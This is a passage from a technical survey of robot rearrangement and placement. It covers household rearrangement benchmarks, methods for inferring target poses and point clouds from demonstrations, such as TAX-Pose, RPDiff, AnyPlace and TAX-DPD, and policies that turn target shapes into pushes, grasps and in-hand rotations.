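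The complete tasks were much harder. A single network trained to do everything performed very badly. Separate skills did better when a perfect planner arranged them in sequence, but small errors accumulated. For example, a robot might open a drawer only partway and then be unable to reach the object inside.

*ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) rebuilt the three tasks with contact physics, which exposed problems that automatic grasping had hidden. It had to add handles to the collision models of the drawers and fridge, because the originals had none. In the validation apartments, the open fridge door stood against a wall and the robot's hand couldn't reach the handle, so a policy that closed the fridge in 87% of training trials never closed it there.

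Object shape also began to matter. For example, the gripper could hold a cracker box only across its shortest side. In TidyHouse's validation apartments, a policy trained on many objects picked up the box in 34% of trials, while one trained only on the box did so in 73%. Shukla and colleagues made other parts of the task easier by giving the robot each object's exact pose from the simulator and letting it teleport between locations instead of driving.

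Results from 2026 suggest that grasping is still a weak point. *GeoHAT* (2026) reports that its policy for wheeled robots with arms placed objects in 73.3% of TidyHouse trials but picked them up in only 30.3%. Three older methods in the same comparison placed objects in 33% to 61% of trials and picked them up in less than 1%. *MoPA* (2026), published three months later, reports an average of 88.3% over seven skills in SetTable, 4.5 percentage points above the next best method, and the highest averages in its comparisons on the other two tasks.

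### Known layouts and furniture

Scores are much higher on a planning benchmark from late 2026. *VARP* (2026) describes a planner that rearranges objects from one given arrangement to another in a confined workspace, open only at the front. It solved 98.25% of 2,000 problems and planned in 0.4 seconds on average. A search method solved 89.5% and took 8.7 seconds, but usually needed fewer moves. In this task, the robot doesn't have to explore a home or work out which objects have changed.

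In *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot must move one to six pieces of furniture to match an overhead picture of the target layout. It sees the room only through its own camera. When the robot fetches a piece from within a metre, the simulator immediately attaches the piece to it.

The test compares bounding boxes on the floor plan and requires an IoU above 0.3. A chair with a 50 cm square footprint can therefore be almost 27 cm from its place, or face backwards, and still pass. The task succeeds only if every piece passes.

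The best policy that Chen and colleagues trained for the task succeeded in 20.2% of test scenes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general vision-language model, succeeded in 23.0% without training on the task. With two or three pieces to move, the trained policy succeeded in 0.5% of scenes, and on average it left the furniture slightly further from its targets than at the start. In most failures, the robot picked up a piece but didn't put it in the right place.

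A planner with perfect knowledge of the room reached 30.2%, and no method solved any scene with four or more pieces. Chen and colleagues conclude that planning for many objects is hard even with perfect perception. But the planner failed in 64% of scenes with only one piece to move, where there is no order to work out. Its path search stopped after 1,000 iterations on a grid with 5 cm spacing, so this limit, rather than the task, may have caused some of the failures.

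Some newer benchmarks don't use target coordinates. *RoboTidy* (2025) argues that specifying a target position for every object takes too many resources for large-scale training and evaluation. Its household tidying tasks pair each object with the container it belongs in.

### What a high score establishes

A high score is good evidence of the abilities a robot needed to earn it, but not of any that the simulator supplied. *VARP* can clearly plan moves in a crowded space, and a robot with a high fixed strict score in AI2-THOR must have noticed what changed and left most other things alone.

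Chen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is planning and spatial reasoning rather than grasping, because systems fail on hard furniture scenes even with simplified handling. The failures do show that planning and spatial reasoning are hard, but no robot in the benchmark had to grasp anything, so they can't show that grasping is easy. The low picking scores in *GeoHAT* suggest that it often isn't.

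Systems that score well on separate skills can also score poorly on whole tasks. If the seven skills in *MoPA* succeeded independently, a robot with an average of 88.3% per skill would complete all seven in a row at most 42% of the time. TidyHouse requires five picks and five placements. With the validation scores of Shukla and colleagues, 77.5% for picking and 66.0% for placing, the same calculation gives 3.5% for the whole task. Shukla and colleagues call such estimates optimistic, because an early skill can leave the robot badly positioned for a later one or disturb an object already in place.

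Success rates also depend on when success is tested. Shukla and colleagues count a skill as successful if its test passes at any time during the trial. *MobileWAM* (2026), which uses the same SetTable skills, requires the test to pass at the end. A trial in which an object reaches its target and then rolls away could therefore succeed only under the first rule.

Two robots with the same score can also behave differently. In PrepareGroceries, the policies of Shukla and colleagues released objects close to the target about as often as they dropped them from more than 15 cm away. Both counted as success, and the simulator doesn't model breakage. Shukla and colleagues also trained new policies only on examples of careful placement, but these still dropped the object in roughly a quarter of their successful releases.

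It is also uncertain how well these scores predict performance on real robots. Shukla and colleagues do not claim that their policies would transfer. Chen and colleagues are more optimistic and cite earlier work in which policies trained with similar simplifications needed only routine adjustments on a real robot. But they did not test on a real robot, and they say that commonly available ones can't yet move furniture reliably.

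## How can a robot work out the target pose from the shapes of two objects?

Most of the benchmarks above give the robot target coordinates or show it the finished arrangement. Outside a benchmark, a robot is more likely to have to hang a new mug on a rack in an unfamiliar place, given a few examples of other mugs hanging on racks. It has to infer the target pose from those examples and the point clouds of the new mug and the rack.

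Hanging a mug on a rack is a relative placement task, which means putting one object into a required pose with respect to another. Pan and colleagues call the mug the action object and the rack the anchor object. Suppose a demonstration ended with the mug in pose T_A∗ and the rack in pose T_B∗. The task also counts as complete in any other poses T_A and T_B for which a single rigid motion T satisfies

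T_A = T T_A∗ and T_B = T T_B∗

The mug would therefore still be in the right place if someone carried the rack across the room with the mug on it, but a target pose fixed in the world frame would then be wrong.

### The cross-pose

Usually the two objects have moved differently since the demonstration. Let T_α be the motion that separates the mug's present pose from the pose in which it hung, and let T_β be the same for the rack. Pan and colleagues define the cross-pose as

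T_AB = T_β T_α⁻¹

The right-hand factor, T_α⁻¹, acts first and undoes the mug's motion, returning the mug to where it hung in the demonstration. T_β then moves the mug the way the rack has moved. Since T_A = T_α T_A∗, applying the cross-pose to the mug gives T_β T_α⁻¹ T_α T_A∗ = T_β T_A∗, which meets the condition above with T = T_β.

For example, suppose the rack has moved 30 cm along x since the demonstration, the mug has moved 10 cm along y, and neither has turned. The mug must move +30 cm along x and −10 cm along y. If both objects had moved by the same amount in the same direction, the two motions would cancel and the mug would not need to move.

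When an object has turned, the order of the two steps matters. In the earlier example, the centre of the hanging mug's base was at (50, 15, 24), in centimetres. Suppose the mug has again moved 10 cm along y, to (50, 25, 24), but the rack has made a quarter turn about the vertical axis through the world's origin, which sends any point (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). Undoing the mug's motion gives (50, 15, 24), and applying the quarter turn then gives the correct target, (−15, 50, 24). Turning the mug first and then subtracting 10 cm along y would put the centre of its base at (−25, 40, 24), about 14 cm from the correct target.

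The robot has only the two point clouds, so it doesn't know T_α or T_β. Pan and colleagues train a network to compute the cross-pose from both clouds together. They point out that if the robot estimated each object's pose separately and combined the results, the errors of the two estimates would accumulate.

### Matching shape descriptors

An earlier approach transfers a demonstrated placement to a new object by finding the points on it that match points on the object in the demonstration. *Neural Descriptor Fields* (Simeonov, Du and colleagues, 2021) does this with descriptors, which are lists of numbers that encode where a point lies relative to the object's features, such as how far it is from a mug's handle and rim. The point doesn't have to be on the surface. For example, the middle of the opening in a handle should have a similar descriptor on every mug, whatever its size.

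These descriptors don't require hand labeling. Simeonov and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a point lies inside an object from a partial point cloud of the object. To do this well, the network has to represent where the object's surface is, and its layers come to encode the point's position relative to the object's parts. The point's descriptor consists of the outputs of all the layers. The network's structure also guarantees that a point keeps the same descriptor when it shifts or turns together with the object's point cloud.

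One matched point fixes only a position, so the method uses a rigid cluster of query points to find a full pose:

1. The program scatters the query points through the bounding box of the rack and computes their descriptors relative to the mug in each demonstration.
2. It averages these descriptors over the demonstrations.
3. For a new mug, it places the cluster in a random pose and measures how far the descriptors are from the average.
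4. It adjusts the cluster's position and orientation in small steps to reduce this difference.

The result is the pose the rack would need relative to the new mug. Since the rack stays put, the robot moves the mug to match that relative pose. The same procedure gives a grasp when the query points are around the gripper.

The simulated robot grasped and hung 88% of unseen upright mugs with ten demonstrations, and 46% with one. Success fell from 88% to 58% when the mugs started in arbitrary poses, even though rotating a complete point cloud can't affect the match. Simeonov and colleagues attribute the drop to partial views, because a tilted mug can expose its underside, which was never visible in the network's views of upright mugs.

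These experiments kept the rack in one known pose. A relational version from 2022 removed that restriction by finding matching frames on both objects, such as one at the handle and one at the peg, and aligning them. *Deep SE(3)-Equivariant Geometric Reasoning for Precise Placement Tasks* notes that a user had to specify which relationship mattered.

### Soft correspondences and a least-squares fit

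TAX-Pose, the method of Pan and colleagues, predicts a destination for every point on the mug and then finds the rigid motion that best fits all of them. Each destination is

vᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ + δᵢ

where the qⱼ are the rack's points and the weights wᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1. The sum is called a soft correspondence because it matches a mug point to a blend of rack points instead of to a single one. A blend of this kind can never lie outside the smallest convex shape that encloses the rack, whereas most of a hanging mug does. The network therefore adds a correction δᵢ, which can move the destination anywhere.

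The network also predicts an importance aᵢ for each point pᵢ of the mug. The program then finds the rotation R and translation t that minimise

Σᵢ aᵢ ‖Rpᵢ + t − vᵢ‖²

This is the registration problem from the first section with weights added. TAX-Pose includes matches in the opposite direction too, from the rack's points to the mug, but they only add more pairs of the same kind. The exact solution takes four steps:

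1. Compute the weighted means p̄ and v̄ of the two sets of points, and subtract them.
2. Form the 3×3 matrix H = Σᵢ aᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)(vᵢ − v̄)ᵀ.
3. Factor it by singular value decomposition as H = UDVᵀ, and set R = V diag(1, 1, det(VUᵀ)) Uᵀ. The middle factor rules out mirror images.
4. Set t = v̄ − Rp̄.

The weights matter because a few parts of the mug determine whether it hangs. Suppose the network predicts correct destinations for the handle, which has 5% of the points, but puts the rest of the mug 1 cm too far in the direction of the handle. With equal weights, the fitted mug is 0.95 cm out of place. If the handle has 90% of the total weight, the error is 0.1 cm. TAX-Pose learned to give more weight to the regions around the handle and the peg. Without the weights, its success on upright mugs fell from 96% to 88%.

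Training needs only the final arrangement from each demonstration. The program moves the mug and the rack apart with random motions, calculates the correct cross-pose from those motions, and penalises the network's errors. In simulation, TAX-Pose grasped and hung 96% of upright mugs after training on ten demonstrations, and 77% after training on one. On a real robot, with both the mug and the rack in new poses, it succeeded in 54% of hanging attempts with ten unseen mugs and 62% with the ten training mugs. These results date from 2022, but the least-squares step is still standard.

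*Deep SE(3)-Equivariant Geometric Reasoning for Precise Placement Tasks* instead finds the destinations from predicted distances. Its network predicts how far each mug point should end up from at least three points on the rack. These distances don't depend on where the objects are now or on the choice of frame. The program then locates each destination v by multilateration, the calculation that finds a receiver's position from its distances to known beacons. It minimises Σₖ (‖qₖ − v‖² − rₖ²)², where rₖ is the predicted distance from rack point qₖ, and finishes with the same least-squares fit. The method guarantees that the predicted placement follows any shift or turn of either complete point cloud, whereas TAX-Pose guarantees this only for shifts.

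### When several placements are valid

All of these methods give one answer, which is a problem when the goal set contains several. Suppose two identical racks stand 60 cm apart, and half the demonstrations place the mug on each. A network trained to minimise squared error must output one position, but its input doesn't show which rack the demonstrator used. If it always predicts the same rack, it is right half the time and 60 cm off the other half, so its mean squared error is 1,800 cm². If it predicts the midpoint, it is always 30 cm off, and its mean squared error is only 900 cm². Training therefore favours the midpoint, which would leave the mug in mid-air between the racks.

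*Learning Distributional Demonstration Spaces for Task-Specific Cross-Pose Estimation* (Wang, Donca and Held, 2024) reports that TAX-Pose placed mugs successfully in 84% of trials with one rack but in only 7% with two, where it tended to put them between the racks.

Wang and colleagues' method, TAX-PoseD, first chooses where to place the object and then computes the pose. One network assigns a probability to every point in the two clouds and draws one point from each. The point drawn from the scene usually lies on the rack where the mug will hang. A modified TAX-Pose then receives every other point's distance from the chosen points and computes a single cross-pose. The method succeeded in 57% of trials with two racks and, without further training, in 59% with three. A version that encoded the choice as a continuous list of numbers reached at most 41% with two racks. Wang and colleagues explain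 that a continuous code must pass through intermediate values between one rack and the other, and those values don't correspond to any valid placement.

Even a bare table can allow several valid placements, because many objects rest stably on more than one face. *FlipToSee* (2026) describes a model that proposes several faces for the object to rest on, in ranked order. The model does not specify the object's position on the table or its rotation about the vertical axis.

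### Removing noise from a pose

RPDiff, the method in *Shelving, Stacking, Hanging*, finds different placements by starting from different guesses. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps. Here the noise is a random rigid motion that displaces a correctly placed object, such as a book in its slot. The network learns to predict the motion that brings the object back.

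Doing this in one large step would cause the same averaging as before. A book far from the shelf could have come from any free slot, so similar starting clouds would have conflicting correct answers. RPDiff therefore trains on five levels of noise and learns to undo one level at a time. When the book is already close to a slot, there is usually one sensible way to move it.

To place a new object, RPDiff works as follows:

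1. It copies the object's point cloud into many random poses within the bounding box of the scene.
2. For each copy, it cuts out the part of the scene near the object and predicts a small motion towards a valid placement.
3. It applies that motion along with a little random movement, which helps the copies settle in different places.
4. It repeats the last two steps with smaller and smaller cut-outs and less random movement.

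If reach and collisions don't restrict the choice, a separate classifier scores the resulting poses and the robot uses the best one.

With several racks on the table, RPDiff hung 86% of mugs when it used shrinking cut-outs and 58% when the network received the whole scene. The cut-outs probably helped because pegs look much alike at close range, wherever the racks stand. In the RPDiff experiments, the relational descriptor method hung 75% of mugs on a single rack with one peg, but none when there were several racks, and it shelved no books.

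With 32 starting poses, RPDiff found a little over half of the available placements on average. It also needed about 1,000 to 3,000 scripted demonstrations per task, compared with ten for TAX-Pose.

### Choosing the spot first

A robot can also choose the spot and calculate the pose in separate steps. *AnyPlace* (Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, a network that accepts pictures and text, for the first step. The user types a request such as "put the vial in the rack." The model marks the vial, the rack and every possible location in the camera image, and the program uses the depth data to convert each location into a 3D point. The program then cuts out the part of the rack's point cloud around that point and passes it, along with the vial's cloud, to a diffusion model much like RPDiff's, which computes the pose.

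Since the diffusion model receives only a small region, its training data doesn't need to include whole racks or shelves like the ones in front of the robot. Zhao and colleagues trained it entirely on 1,489 computer-generated objects in 5,370 stable placements, which covered stacking, insertion and hanging.

In simulation, AnyPlace inserted vials into racks with many holes in 92.7% of trials, against 16.5% for RPDiff with the same training data. The two were almost level on cup hanging, at 94.8% and 92.0%. RPDiff ran without its classifier, which may have lowered its scores, but the results suggest proposing the spot first helps most when many small openings are close together, and less when the difficulty is precision. With a single hole, AnyPlace inserted a peg in only 31% of trials and RPDiff in 23%.

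On a real robot, AnyPlace filled eight of ten available holes in a laboratory vial rack, and RPDiff filled none. The robot used a preset grasp, so the test did not include finding a grasp that suits the placement. Training one model for all kinds of placement lowered success at vial insertion in simulation from 92.7% to 75.3%.

In AnyPlace, the user's words affect only which objects are chosen and which spot is used. If a bottle could either stand or lie at the same place on a shelf, AnyPlace can't follow an instruction about which to do. In its insertion tests, it also predicted upside-down poses about as often as upright ones, because the two ends of the objects looked nearly the same.

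*GALA* (2026) uses a language model for the whole prediction. The model takes the object's point cloud, the scene and an instruction such as "put the table against the west wall and in front of the sofa", and outputs a position and three angles. *AnySlot* (2026) handles instructions that specify one slot among many that look alike. A method that samples any valid slot would fail this task, because only one slot is in the goal set. *AnySlot* instead uses an image generator to turn the instruction into a picture of the goal, and a policy then places the object.

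### Generating the target point cloud

Most of the methods so far end with a pose. *Disentangled Point Diffusion for Precise Object Placement* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced TAX-DPD, which instead generates a target point cloud and computes a pose from it only if the object is rigid. Each point of the object has its own destination in the generated cloud, so the correspondences are known from the start.

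TAX-DPD also begins by choosing a spot, but it learns to do so from demonstrations. For every point sᵢ in the scene, a network outputs a weight wᵢ and an offset rᵢ, so that sᵢ + rᵢ is a guess at where the object's centre should go. The weights sum to 1, and the program draws one of the guesses with these probabilities. Training minimises

L = −log Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−‖sᵢ + rᵢ − μ‖² / 2σ²)

where μ is the object's centre in the demonstration and σ sets how close a guess has to be. With the two racks from before, a network that puts half the weight exactly on each correct centre has a loss of about log 2, or 0.7. With σ at 5 cm, a network that puts all its weight on the midpoint, 30 cm from either centre, has a loss of 18. This measure therefore rewards keeping both options, whereas squared error rewards averaging them.

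A diffusion model then generates the cloud around the chosen centre ĝ. It splits the target cloud into two parts:

P∗ = φ + ρ + ĝ

Here φ holds the positions of all the points relative to their own mean, which captures how the object should be turned. The single vector ρ corrects the remaining error in the centre. Both start as random noise, which the network removes from them together over 100 steps. At every step, the network receives the scene with the current guess in place, so it can account for how the two surfaces fit.

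The generated points don't necessarily keep their original distances from one another, so the cloud can be slightly bent. The program recovers a rigid motion using RANSAC, which prevents a few badly placed points from distorting the result. It repeatedly picks three points, computes the rigid motion that takes them to their destinations, and counts how many other points the same motion brings close to their own destinations. It then keeps the motion with the highest count and refines it with a least-squares fit over the points counted for that motion.

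### Are points better than poses?

He and colleagues tested TAX-DPD on the five tasks from RPDiff. Each task has 100 trials with unseen shapes, and the score depends on the final state of the simulator. The simulator contains no robot. A controller moves the object directly from a hand-set starting offset to the predicted pose, so the scores measure the quality of the predicted pose, not the ability to grasp or reach. They also built a nearly identical version of TAX-DPD that removes noise from a pose instead of from points.

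| Task | RPDiff | TAX-DPD, pose version | TAX-DPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on one rack with one peg | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Mug on one rack with two pegs | 83% | 92% | 97% |
| Mug on one of several racks with two pegs | 86% | 89% | 95% |
| Book in a partly filled shelf | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Can on a stack or an open shelf | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 97% |

TAX-DPD averages nine percentage points higher than RPDiff, and the version of TAX-DPD that predicts a pose averages about five higher. The difference between the two versions, about four percentage points, is the best estimate of how much it helps to predict points instead of a pose. A difference of that size over 500 trials is unlikely to be chance, and the version that predicts points does better on every task.

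But generating points isn't enough on its own. When He and colleagues removed the split into φ and ρ, the average fell to 72%, well below RPDiff. TAX3D, an older method that also generates target points, averaged 48%. Without the initial choice of centre, TAX-DPD dropped to 83%.

He and colleagues argue that predicting points helps because a consistent object frame is hard to define across different shapes. In the first section, for example, the scaled-down mug's handle missed the peg when the mug was placed in the original mug's target pose. A network that predicts points can treat the handle the same way on both mugs. They tested this on two versions of the task with several racks. With one fixed mug shape and a fixed set of racks, predicting points scored 98% and predicting poses scored 97%. With many unseen shapes of mugs and racks, the scores were 95% for points and 89% for poses.

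Their explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. If each figure comes from 100 trials, as elsewhere in their simulations, chance could produce a gap of six percentage points. Using points also helped only slightly more on the three mug tasks (three to six percentage points) than on the book and can tasks (three and four). The results are therefore stronger evidence that points improved this particular system than that varied shapes are the reason.

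He and colleagues then tested TAX-DPD on a real robot arm that had to plug in electrical connectors, with 20 demonstrations per task. The tasks required accuracy of about a millimetre and one to two degrees, and the connector started in a different pose in the gripper each time. TAX-DPD succeeded in all 20 trials with a waterproof connector, 16 of 20 with a 25-pin DSUB connector and 17 of 20 with an SSD connector. It also succeeded in 18 of 20 trials of a fourth task, in which the waterproof connector could go in more than one place. With the DSUB connector, the average position error was 0.5 mm in the successful trials and 2.0 mm in the failed ones.

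TAX-Pose succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with each of the waterproof and DSUB connectors, but in none with the SSD connector. He and colleagues attribute this to the SSD connector's height, which turns small rotation errors at its bottom face into large position errors at the gripper. But TAX-Pose's average rotation error was already large, at nearly 14°. The trials show that generating a target cloud can be precise enough for real insertions, and that TAX-DPD is the more reliable of these two methods. They don't compare predicting points with predicting poses, because TAX-Pose also predicts a destination for each point before it fits a motion.

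The clearest advantage of points is that they also work for objects without a single pose. In a simulated task, a robot had to hang a cloth with two holes on either of two hangers. The pose version couldn't express this goal, since no single rotation and translation describes how a cloth folds. TAX-DPD generated the target shape of the cloth, and a trained policy moved the cloth towards it. The policy succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 50% when it received targets from TAX3D.

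### What the methods need

All of these methods need the moving object's points separated from the rest of the scene. TAX-Pose also needs the anchor separated from its surroundings, while RPDiff and TAX-DPD treat everything except the moving object as the scene. In the connector experiments, people defined 3D boxes by hand to cut out the plug and the socket. They also tuned the robot's poses for recording each part, so that the part was close enough to a camera. AnyPlace separates the objects automatically, using its vision-language model and a segmentation model.

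The methods also depend on examples of the finished task. Ten may be enough when the network has a strong geometric structure built in, but the variety of the examples matters too. If every demonstration hangs the mug with its rim to the left, the demonstrations contain no evidence that hanging it with the rim to the right would work equally well.

Training TAX-DPD also requires knowing where each point of the object went in the demonstration. For a rigid object in a gripper, the robot can calculate this from the motion of its own arm. A cloth changes shape as it moves, so somebody would have to track its surface. He et al. say they tested cloth only in simulation because this tracking is difficult.

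A robot can also hang a mug without an explicit target pose, using a policy that maps camera images directly to arm movements. He et al. wrote in April 2026 that such policies had not yet shown the precision needed for tight fits or robust performance on new shapes. Six months later, *Relational Geometry Forcing for World Action Models* (2026) reported a 100% success rate on a simulated mug-hanging task where seven earlier policies had success rates between 18% and 72%. RPDiff and TAX-DPD were tested on different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But hanging a mug in simulation is no longer good evidence that a robot needs a separate step to predict the target. Millimetre-scale insertion of real connectors, learned from 20 demonstrations, is stronger evidence for that step.

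## How does a robot turn a target shape into motion?

To move an object to a target pose or point cloud, a robot can compute the rigid motion from the current cloud to the target cloud and use a motion planner to carry it out. A trained policy can instead compare the current geometry with the target and choose one movement at a time. The robot can also use a model to predict how the object's points would move under many possible actions, then pick the action predicted to bring them closest to their targets.

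### Registering the clouds and planning a path

Suppose registration finds that a rigid motion T takes the mug's current cloud to its target cloud. If the gripper already holds the mug and the mug doesn't slip, the gripper has to make the same motion. Its target pose is

G∗ = TG

where G is the gripper's current pose. A motion planner then searches for a path of the arm from G to G∗. These steps are the same when T comes from a network such as TAX-Pose or from a generated video of the task.

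Finding T is usually the hard part. Iterative closest point (ICP), the algorithm from the first section, needs a rough alignment to start from. *Global registration*, a tutorial for the open-source library Open3D, therefore starts with a global method, which needs no initial alignment but fits less tightly. This method thins out both clouds, describes the shape of the surface around each remaining point, and uses RANSAC to find a motion that aligns many of the points with matching descriptions. ICP then refines the result. In one Open3D example, the global step leaves matched points about 2.6 cm apart, which would be too far for hanging a mug on a peg by its handle.

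Registration works best when both clouds show the same parts of the object. When the clouds overlap little, ICP often finds the wrong alignment, as *Robust Partial 3D Point Cloud Registration via Confidence Estimation under Global Context* (2025) notes. The method in *Correspondence-Free Fast and Robust Spherical Point Pattern Registration* (2025) works reliably when the overlap is more than 65%, but fails in an example with about 20%. Newer learned methods have the same weakness. *Register Any Point* (2025) reports that its model sometimes fails when the overlap is very low.

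A more thorough search doesn't necessarily help. *A Direct Semi-Exhaustive Search Method for Robust, Partial-to-Full Point Cloud Registration* (2025) points out that even the best-scoring alignment can be poor if the clouds are noisy or incomplete. *Toward Zero-Shot Point Cloud Registration Across Diverse Scales, Scenes, and Sensor Setups* (2026) illustrates the problem with two L-shaped clouds, which might overlap along their long arms, along their short arms or completely, depending on which parts of the scene both views captured.

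The same thing can happen with a mug. Suppose a single camera, level with the mug, recorded the target with the handle on the right, and the handle is now on the left. The correct motion is a half turn. But each cloud contains only the side of the wall that faced the camera, so the two clouds show opposite sides of the mug. After the half turn, the wall points in the current cloud lie at the back, where the target cloud has no points, and little apart from the handle matches. If the mug stays where it is, the two walls coincide and about 95% of the points match. A program that maximises the number of matched points would therefore leave the mug as it is.

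Symmetry causes similar errors. *TurboReg* (2025) lists strong symmetry and extremely low overlap as reasons its method finds too few consistent matches. Adding cameras makes low overlap less of a problem, but it doesn't help with an object whose shape really is symmetric.

Planning the whole motion in advance has two other drawbacks. If the mug slips in the gripper halfway, the robot won't correct for it unless it looks again. The gripper also has to be able to hold the object, which rules out a phone lying flat on a table or a box wider than the fingers can open.

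### Pushing an object towards its target

A robot can move such objects by pushing, tilting or flipping them, which roboticists call non-prehensile manipulation. The object doesn't move rigidly with the gripper, so knowing T isn't enough to work out what the arm should do.

*HACMan* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that turns a target shape into motion. In this method, a program tries actions in simulation and learns from a numerical reward. At each step, the policy picks a point on the object to touch and a short movement to make after contact. The gripper then withdraws and the cameras record a new point cloud, so later pushes can correct errors from earlier ones.

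The policy receives the target as a point flow. If a point is now at xᵢ and belongs at xᵢ′, its flow is

Δxᵢ = xᵢ′ − xᵢ

and the policy receives these three numbers along with the point. The reward is minus the average length of the flows, which is the ADD measure from the second section with its sign reversed. An attempt succeeds if the average falls below 3 cm within ten pushes.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same kind of policy with the target in two other formats. The table shows success rates on the training objects. In the sliding task, the cube always starts in the same pose and only has to move across the tabletop.

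| Format of the target | One cube, sliding only | One cube, any stable pose | 32 objects, any stable pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cloud added to the current cloud | 98.9% | 18.1% | 15.3% |
| Required rotation and translation, attached to every point | 100% | 99.4% | 80.8% |
| Point flow | 100% | 99.7% | 85.4% |

The target cloud contains enough information for all three tasks, but a policy that receives it has to learn from the reward alone which points correspond. The other two formats are computed from correspondences, so the points are already matched before the policy acts. Having the points matched in advance seems to matter much more than the choice between flow and a rigid motion, although flow had a larger advantage on a set of cylindrical objects (87.9% against 63.1%).

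Moving the object closer to the target with every push is often the wrong strategy. The policy that Zhou and colleagues trained sometimes pushed an object away from its target first, to make room to flip it. When they trained a version of the policy to maximise only the immediate reward, success on the 32 objects fell to 29.3%. That version often matched the object's position but not its orientation.

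In simulation, the policy also succeeded in 82.7% of trials with objects from categories it hadn't trained on, and in 95.1% when it was allowed 30 pushes.

In simulation, the program has the exact flow. On a real robot, Zhou and colleagues recorded target clouds by placing each object by hand, and estimated the flow before every push with Open3D's global registration followed by ICP. The robot succeeded in 100 of 200 trials with ten new objects. It reached 70% of the targets that required only sliding and turning on the table, and 40% of those that required tipping the object over.

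The registration estimate also determined when a trial ended, and by that estimate the robot succeeded 122 times. In 22 of those trials, people checking the results found that the estimated alignment was badly wrong. Nine of the 22 involved a single red bottle. Counting all 122 as successes would raise the success rate from 50% to 61%, but that figure doesn't show how the policy would do with perfect registration, because a wrong estimate can also misdirect pushes earlier in a trial.

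### Combining pushes and grasps

HACMan's targets are all poses in which the object can rest on the table. The policy in *Uni-PNP* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can also reach poses in mid-air, because it learns pushing and grasping together. For instance, it can tip a flat object against the table with one finger and then close the gripper around it. The policy receives point clouds of the object and the gripper, and a target pose. To succeed, it must keep the object within 5 cm and 0.1 radians (about 6°) of the target for one second.

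The test objects started in positions where a grasp planner found no collision-free grasp. The policy succeeded in 76.4% of simulated trials with 1,218 training objects, compared with 55.9% for the next best method. With 249 new objects and a gripper it hadn't trained with, it succeeded in 57.9%, compared with 40.1%.

Before training the policy, Zhu and colleagues trained its point-cloud network to predict how an object would move when a gripper touched it and moved in a given way. The policy succeeded far less often, only 10.9% of the time, when they instead trained the same network to predict where contact would occur. A more elaborate network scored about 55% with either kind of pretraining.

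The choice of training targets affected what the policy learned. One version trained first on targets where the object rests on the table, and reached 70%. It then made no progress when the targets could be anywhere, because it had learned to push objects with a closed gripper and had never needed to lift them. Starting with objects that were easy to grasp worked better. The real-robot results are example trials, with no success rate given.

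### Rotating an object in the hand

A robot hand can also turn an object between its fingers, as a person turns a screwdriver after picking it up. The controller in *Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur and colleagues, 2022) does this with one depth camera and hands costing less than $5,000. Its target is a point cloud of the object in the desired orientation. Chen and colleagues chose not to estimate poses because they had no consistent way to define a common coordinate frame for objects of different shapes.

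Learning from point clouds by trial and error is slow, so researchers trained the controller in two stages. First, they used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a "teacher" policy that had access to the object's exact pose and velocity. The teacher could turn many different objects, although it received no information about their shape. A "student" policy then learned to choose the same actions from point clouds. The student began with complete synthetic clouds and then practised on clouds from simulated cameras, which made the training five times faster.

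On the real hand, with a table under the object, the final orientation was within 0.4 radians (23°) of the target in 81% of trials with the seven training shapes. With five new shapes, the success rate was 45%, or 55% with soft fingertips. The 0.4-radian tolerance is four times as wide as *Uni-PNP*'s, so the success rates aren't comparable.

Many of the large errors occurred because the controller stopped at the wrong moment. One object looked nearly symmetric as a point cloud, and the controller often stopped with it turned about 180° from its target. The hand could also drop objects when holding them in the air. It dropped a toy duck, a shape it hadn't trained on, in 56% of trials. When it kept hold of the duck, it turned it to within 0.4 radians of its target 75% of the time.

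For household objects, Chen and colleagues made the target clouds by scanning the objects with a tablet app. The scans were imperfect, but the hand could still use them.

### What should the policy compare?

HACMan needs correspondences, and the controller in *Visual Dexterity* needs a teacher. Dighe and Dantu, whose experiment on goal formats appeared in the first section, wanted to train a policy from current and target clouds without either. The table compares six policies for the simulated hand and gives the range over the four objects (a peach, a pear, a Rubik's cube and a tuna can).

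| What the policy received | Successes in 100 trials | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact poses | 100 | 25–92 |
| Current and target clouds, trained by imitating a teacher | 100 | 42–129 |
| Point flow from exact poses | 100 | 48–314 |
| Learned embeddings of both clouds | 100 | 71–154 |
| Poses from an estimator | 33–58 | 599–1,556 |
| Point flow from registration | 22–37 | 634–930 |

The two policies that used point flow differed only in where the flow came from, so registration caused the drop from 100 successes to between 22 and 37. Registration may be able to do better than this. Dighe and Dantu cite Open3D's method for coloured clouds, which according to Open3D relies on a rough starting alignment, but they don't explain how they supplied one while the object was turning.

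The policy trained by imitation shows that the two clouds contain all the information this task needs. The difficulty is learning to use that information from rewards alone, and the learned embeddings are meant to solve it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from its input, in this case 128 numbers for each cloud. Let φ be the network, and let P₁ and P₂ be clouds of the same object in the orientations q₁ and q₂, written as quaternions. Training minimises the average of

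(‖φ(P₁) − φ(P₂)‖ − 2 arccos|⟨q₁, q₂⟩|)²

The first term is the distance between the two embeddings, and the second is the angle between the two orientations. For example, if two clouds of the pear are a quarter turn apart, the angle is 1.57 radians. If their embeddings are only 1.0 apart, the loss is 0.57², or about 0.32, and training pushes the embeddings further apart.

No network can reduce this loss to zero for every pair. For example, if the pear is rotated to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° about the same axis, the embeddings for 0° and 180° must be π apart. The embeddings for 90° and 270° must each be π/2 from both, so they must lie at the same point, exactly halfway between them. But they must also be π apart from each other, which is impossible. The network can still match small angles closely, and these matter most when the object is almost in place.

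Dighe and Dantu trained the network first, then kept it fixed while the policy learned. As they trained the network, they hid more and more points to prepare it for fingers covering the object. The policy received the embeddings of both clouds, the clouds' centres and the state of the hand. Turns about the same axis shifted the embedding in nearly the same direction, so the policy could learn which way to turn the object as well as how far.

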